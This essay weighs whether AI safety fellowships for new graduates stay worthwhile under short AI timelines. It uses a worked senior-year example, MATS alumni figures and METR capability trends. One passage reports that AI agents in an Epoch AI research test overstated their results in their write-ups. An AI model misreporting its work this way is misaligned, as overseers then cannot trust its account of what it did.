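Another worry is that there may be too few jobs for the estimated 2,300 fellows. Erwan counts only two to three thousand people working full-time on making AI go well, and Kidd estimates that the field grows by about 25% a year. That implies 500 to 750 additional jobs a year, or one for every three to five fellows. Competition is less severe than this ratio suggests, because some people do several fellowships, some go back to their degrees and some replace people who leave. But the success of MATS alumni is weak evidence about the prospects of a fellow at the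 twentieth-best programme, and the next fellowship a funder pays for is likely to do less good than the average one so far.

Supporters can answer that the number of jobs isn't fixed. Alumni start organisations, and one reader of Bergal's post expected donors from Anthropic to bring much more money into the field soon. Good people and projects would then be scarcer than money, and programmes need time to produce them.

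### Fellows who work on making AI more powerful

Some alumni take jobs in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Kidd said in a reply to Bergal's post that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. At that ratio, if about three-quarters of alumni work in safety, roughly one in eleven works on capabilities.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does. Kidd guessed that one typical new safety researcher offsets the harm from about 100 new capabilities researchers, and considered ten a reasonable figure too. By either estimate, the benefit of MATS far exceeds the harm. The usual reason for such estimates is that safety is the smaller field. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each side lowers the ratio from 10:1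 to 7:1.

But the number of capabilities researchers matters as well as the ratio. If the extra 500 bring dangerous AI closer, everyone working on safety has less time, however many of them there are. One critic argued that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the whole movement to prevent catastrophe. Bergal also expects any such effect to be much smaller from now on, because AI already attracts enormous interest and money from people who have never heard of AI safety.

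That reply is fairly convincing for one more graduate joining a company with thousands of staff, but less so for programmes that train people directly for capabilities work. According to USC Viterbi, the Anthropic programme has tracks in machine-learning systems and performance and in reinforcement learning, as well as in AI safety and security. Funders who worry about speeding up AI have more reason to check where graduates of such tracks end up than to avoid early-career fellowships altogether.

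## Whether short timelines make fellowships for new graduates less valuable

The multiplier argument for fellowships depends on long careers. But many people in AI safety have short timelines, meaning they expect AI to be able to do most expert work, including AI research, within a few years. If they are right, this year's recruits may have only two or three years to be useful.

Newcomers to AI safety have to learn before they can contribute. Their time to usefulness is the time between their first serious engagement with the field and their first useful contribution. Short timelines don't reduce it, so all the years they remove from a career are useful ones. AI may also take over beginners' work before it takes over experienced people's work, which would end a graduate's useful years even sooner. Experienced professionals supposedly start contributing earlier and have skills that stay valuable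 for longer, so on this argument, field-builders who expect short timelines should recruit them instead of graduates.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A senior-year is what an experienced person produces in a year. A fellow takes up 10% of a supervisor's time throughout and produces 0.4 senior-years per year once useful. If *T* is the number of years left and *u* is the number of years before the fellow becomes useful, the net gain in senior-years is 0.4 × (*T* − *u*) − 0.1 × *T*, provided *u* is less than *T*.

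With two years left, a fellow who becomes useful after nine months adds 0.5 senior-years of work and takes 0.2 senior-years of supervision, a net gain of 0.3. A fellow who needs three years does not become useful in time, so the field loses the 0.2 spent on supervision. A mid-career entrant who reaches full output after six months and needs no supervision adds 1.5. The table also gives the results with eight years left, and two variations.

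| Entrant | Two years left | Eight years left |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow, useful after nine months | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Fellow, useful after three years | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Fellow, useful after nine months, who matches a senior and needs no supervision after four years | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Mid-career entrant, full output after six months, no supervision | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Mid-career entrant, full output after 18 months, supervised like a fellow | 0.3 | 5.7 |

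The mid-career entrant in the fourth row is worth more than any fellow in both columns, but mostly because the example assumes that a professional produces two and a half times as much. The timeline has little effect on this ranking. Shortening it from eight years to two cuts the quick fellow's value by 86% and the professional's by 80%. One professional is worth about 3.6 quick fellows on the long timeline and five on the short one. Someone who prefers professionals for their higher output should prefer them on long timelines too.

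Short timelines reduce the value of the other two fellows much more. The slow one becomes a net loss instead of a net gain. The one who grows into a senior role loses 94% of their value, because their most valuable years all come after the fourth. This weakens the case for fellowships, much of which is that fellows become the supervisors the field can't hire from elsewhere. Even Marius Hobbhahn had prepared for seven years before he founded Apollo Research. Most fellows who become supervisors need some years to do so, and short timelines may not leave them enough time.

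The professional's advantage also depends on learning quickly and needing little supervision. If the same person takes 18 months to reach full output and needs as much supervision as a fellow, the gain over two years falls to 0.3, the same as the quick fellow's. Which row is realistic depends on the job. A manager may need only weeks to learn about the field, but an engineer moving into safety research may need six months or more. Slow hiring can also use up much of the two years. Someone who spends eight months in a hiring process, as one professional did, and then six months getting up to speed has only ten months left. Fellows also have to find jobs, though their mentors can vouch for them.

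The amount of supervision fellows need matters almost as much as how soon they become useful. If a quick fellow takes up 25% of a supervisor's time instead of 10%, the net gain over two years is zero. The comparison is also per person, but programmes recruit fellows and professionals in different numbers and at different costs. Five quick fellows add as much in two years as one good professional, but they take up half of a supervisor's time, which the field may not have.

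### How quickly people become useful

In this example, a fellow is worth supervising only if the time left is more than a third longer than the time they need to become useful. The time left must exceed one year for a fellow who needs nine months, and four years for one who needs three years. The result therefore depends heavily on how long a typical fellow takes to become useful.

In the comments on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a reader asked whether timelines should affect the choice between direct work and field-building. Someone replied that short timelines count somewhat against work with much younger people, such as high-school students, but that most field-building would still look very good even on very short timelines. This was because they had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after getting involved.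 Another participant added that high-school students sometimes do so too. Neither of the people who answered gave figures for how often this happens.

Some of the people Bergal interviewed did move that fast. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the year after his degree doing AI safety internships. He calls the first "kind of useless" for its impact and the second not particularly impactful, but he learned from them what a career in the field would be like. He then took a job at Anthropic, where he found the work that suited him. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material he would help teach at Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp. That led to an internship, and he had a job offer from a grant-maker by the time he graduated. These are success stories, but Nanda's shows that even a very able graduate can spend most of a year on work that is useful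 mainly as preparation.

An organiser of a student AI safety group at the University of Chicago estimated that an impressive first-year student with no research experience would need much longer, at least three years, to reach an organisation that does good research. A first research project might shorten this by about a year. The organiser acknowledged that this is too slow for the timelines in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

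These estimates don't really conflict. The Chicago organiser was describing people at the very start, and a job at a good organisation is a higher bar than a first useful contribution. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a 2023 post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, said that a few people had contributed usefully within their first year, but that they generally had backgrounds in machine learning. MATS also prefers people with a head start. Nine months is plausible for people like these, and three years for many first-year undergraduates. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger argument against teaching beginners than against a selective fellowship, even though both count as early-career recruiting.

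### Falling behind AI

Starting quickly doesn't help if AI improves at the work faster than the recruit does. Another commenter on Bergal's post thought that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year would "forever lag behind frontier AI systems" at research. They expected AI to outdo top experts in 2028, and would already give lower priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

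One person replied that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research. This person thought most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake and what might reduce the risk. Tools that help countries or companies coordinate could also do a lot of good. The same person doubted the argument even for research, because field-building attracts very able people who already use AI to improve their work, and AI can fill gaps in their knowledge.

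The reply was that people who can't contribute to research have trouble advancing, even if their eventual impact would be outside research, because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them and so give them fewer opportunities. A participant who shared the worry about automation accepted that it applies much less to policy and communications, but expected that people without a minimum of context on AI safety would soon be replaceable even as managers of AI agents, because another AI agent could manage them.

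That last point is as much of a problem for mid-career entrants as for graduates, because neither group starts with context. The forecast about falling behind isn't specific to the young either, since an experienced machine-learning engineer who joins a safety team to run experiments could also fall behind AI. The exchange is a stronger argument for training fewer researchers than for training older ones. The field-builders who train generalists reached a similar view. They think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work, and they see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the most talented tenth.

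Employers expect a less drastic change. In interviews MATS conducted in late 2025, organisations predicted that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. They expected research taste, strategic judgement, skill with people and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. Most of the technical organisations also thought that Connectors, the researchers who open new agendas, would become more valuable within two years. John Teichman, who did the interviews, later said that large AI companies still wanted Iterators to run experiments, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. He said the companies were looking for people closer to a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or for Iterators with extremely good taste.

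If that happens, junior work could run out long before the period in the worked example ends. Suppose the quick fellow has eight years left, but AI takes over junior work after three and the fellow has learned to do nothing else. The net gain falls from 2.1 senior-years to 0.6. A graduate's prospects may therefore depend more on whether they develop judgement in those three years than on when AI can do everything.

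### What AI can already do

The best evidence about junior technical work comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

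METR's time-horizon measurements come close to comparing AI models directly with a junior hire. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that their lengths reflect the time a new hire or freelancer with little context would need. An experienced insider might be much faster. The people METR pays to attempt the tasks average about five years of relevant experience, more than most new graduates have. A fellow who mainly carries out well-defined coding tasks already faces strong competition from AI.

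The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The gap between tests and ordinary work is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizon estimates based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real projects are messier than tests, so a junior researcher may remain useful for some time after a model with a long horizon appears.

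AI has done worse at choosing and inventing research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's gain. In their write-ups, the agents overstated what they had done. The test compared them against only one human invention, so it's a small sample of what researchers do.

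METR's own tests of judgement gave a similar result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But the newest models are "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year ago were clearly below it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average.

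These results broadly support MATS's interviewees. AI is taking over well-specified technical work first and lags on judgement, though perhaps by only a few years. That favours senior safety researchers more than mid-career entrants. But a mid-career engineer's experience helps with AI coding tools. MATS heard that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically and build programs that someone has to rewrite. Kidd thinks young people may be unusually good with the newest tools. These are only impressions, and both may be right, since a person can be quick with a tool and bad at checking its output.

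Fellowships could respond by having fellows spend less time writing code and more time choosing questions, with AI agents running the experiments. They would also have to get better at identifying fellows with good judgement. Some organisations told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted something shorter, such as a four-week work trial, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but would remove most of the research. This would suit employers who need to hire quickly, but would leave fellows little time to learn.

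### Planning when nobody knows the date

Forecast timelines have become much shorter in the past few months. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential information from Anthropic. According to this summary, METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

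The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. His estimate moved by a year or so in about the time it takes to run one fellowship. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved his forecast for the automation of coding, a lesser milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

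Others changed their views less. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also concluded that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but remained unsure whether progress would then keep accelerating, partly because a shortage of computing power could hold it back. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa described a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, though it predates this autumn's evidence.

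If useful human work ended a year from now, the quick fellow in the worked example would break even and the good professional would add half a senior-year. But a superhuman AI researcher wouldn't necessarily end useful human work. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a company with such an AI might still do better with people and AI together than with AI alone. Governments would also still need people to explain what was happening and negotiate over it. Policy people and managers therefore have more years of useful work left than researchers, at any age.

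Kidd's 2023 post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* proposes a way to plan without settling on a date for the arrival of AI as capable as humans. A person writes down how likely they think it is to arrive in 2027, 2032 or 2042, and what they would do if they were certain of each date. They estimate how much good each plan would do, multiply that by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result. Kidd wrote the post for people who were dropping everything for short-timeline projects without the skills to contribute much. He said that most people without research experience should have different plans for different dates, and suggested that those who dislike risk could blend them. One commenter objected that people who choose a PhD on these grounds underestimate what they could do on short timelines, especially outside research.

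To apply the same idea to the worked example, suppose there is a 70% chance that two years remain and a 30% chance that eight do. On average, the professional is then worth 3.3 senior-years, the quick fellow 0.84 and the slow fellow 0.22, so their order doesn't change. Three-quarters of the quick fellow's value comes from the eight-year case. The slow fellow's expected value would be negative only if the chance of the two-year timeline were above 86%.

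This calculation treats a year of work as equally valuable in both futures. If dangerous AI arrives in two years, far fewer people will have worked on the problem, and each person's work may matter more. If we count work and supervision three times as heavily in the short future, the slow fellow's value falls from 0.22 to a small loss, while the quick fellow's rises to 1.26. So someone with fairly short timelines can reasonably stop teaching beginners and still pay for selective fellowships.

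Student groups have discussed such a change. Organisers working with Georgia Tech faculty planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, though the reason they gave was that students would soon get those skills elsewhere. The Chicago organiser replied that the students most serious about short timelines tend to drop out of college, as three at Chicago had done, and that for those who stay, it made sense to plan for a world with five or more years left. The organiser thought short timelines much less likely than most other organisers did, and suspected that their own doubts were why they kept finding arguments for planning further ahead.

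Large programmes and their funders have been slower to turn away from young people. In early 2026, Bergal still considered university groups and workshops for young people "extremely neglected" relative to their past achievements. For 2026, MATS planned far more places for fellows than for experienced researchers in its Residency. Bergal's assessment and MATS's plans both came before this autumn's forecasts.
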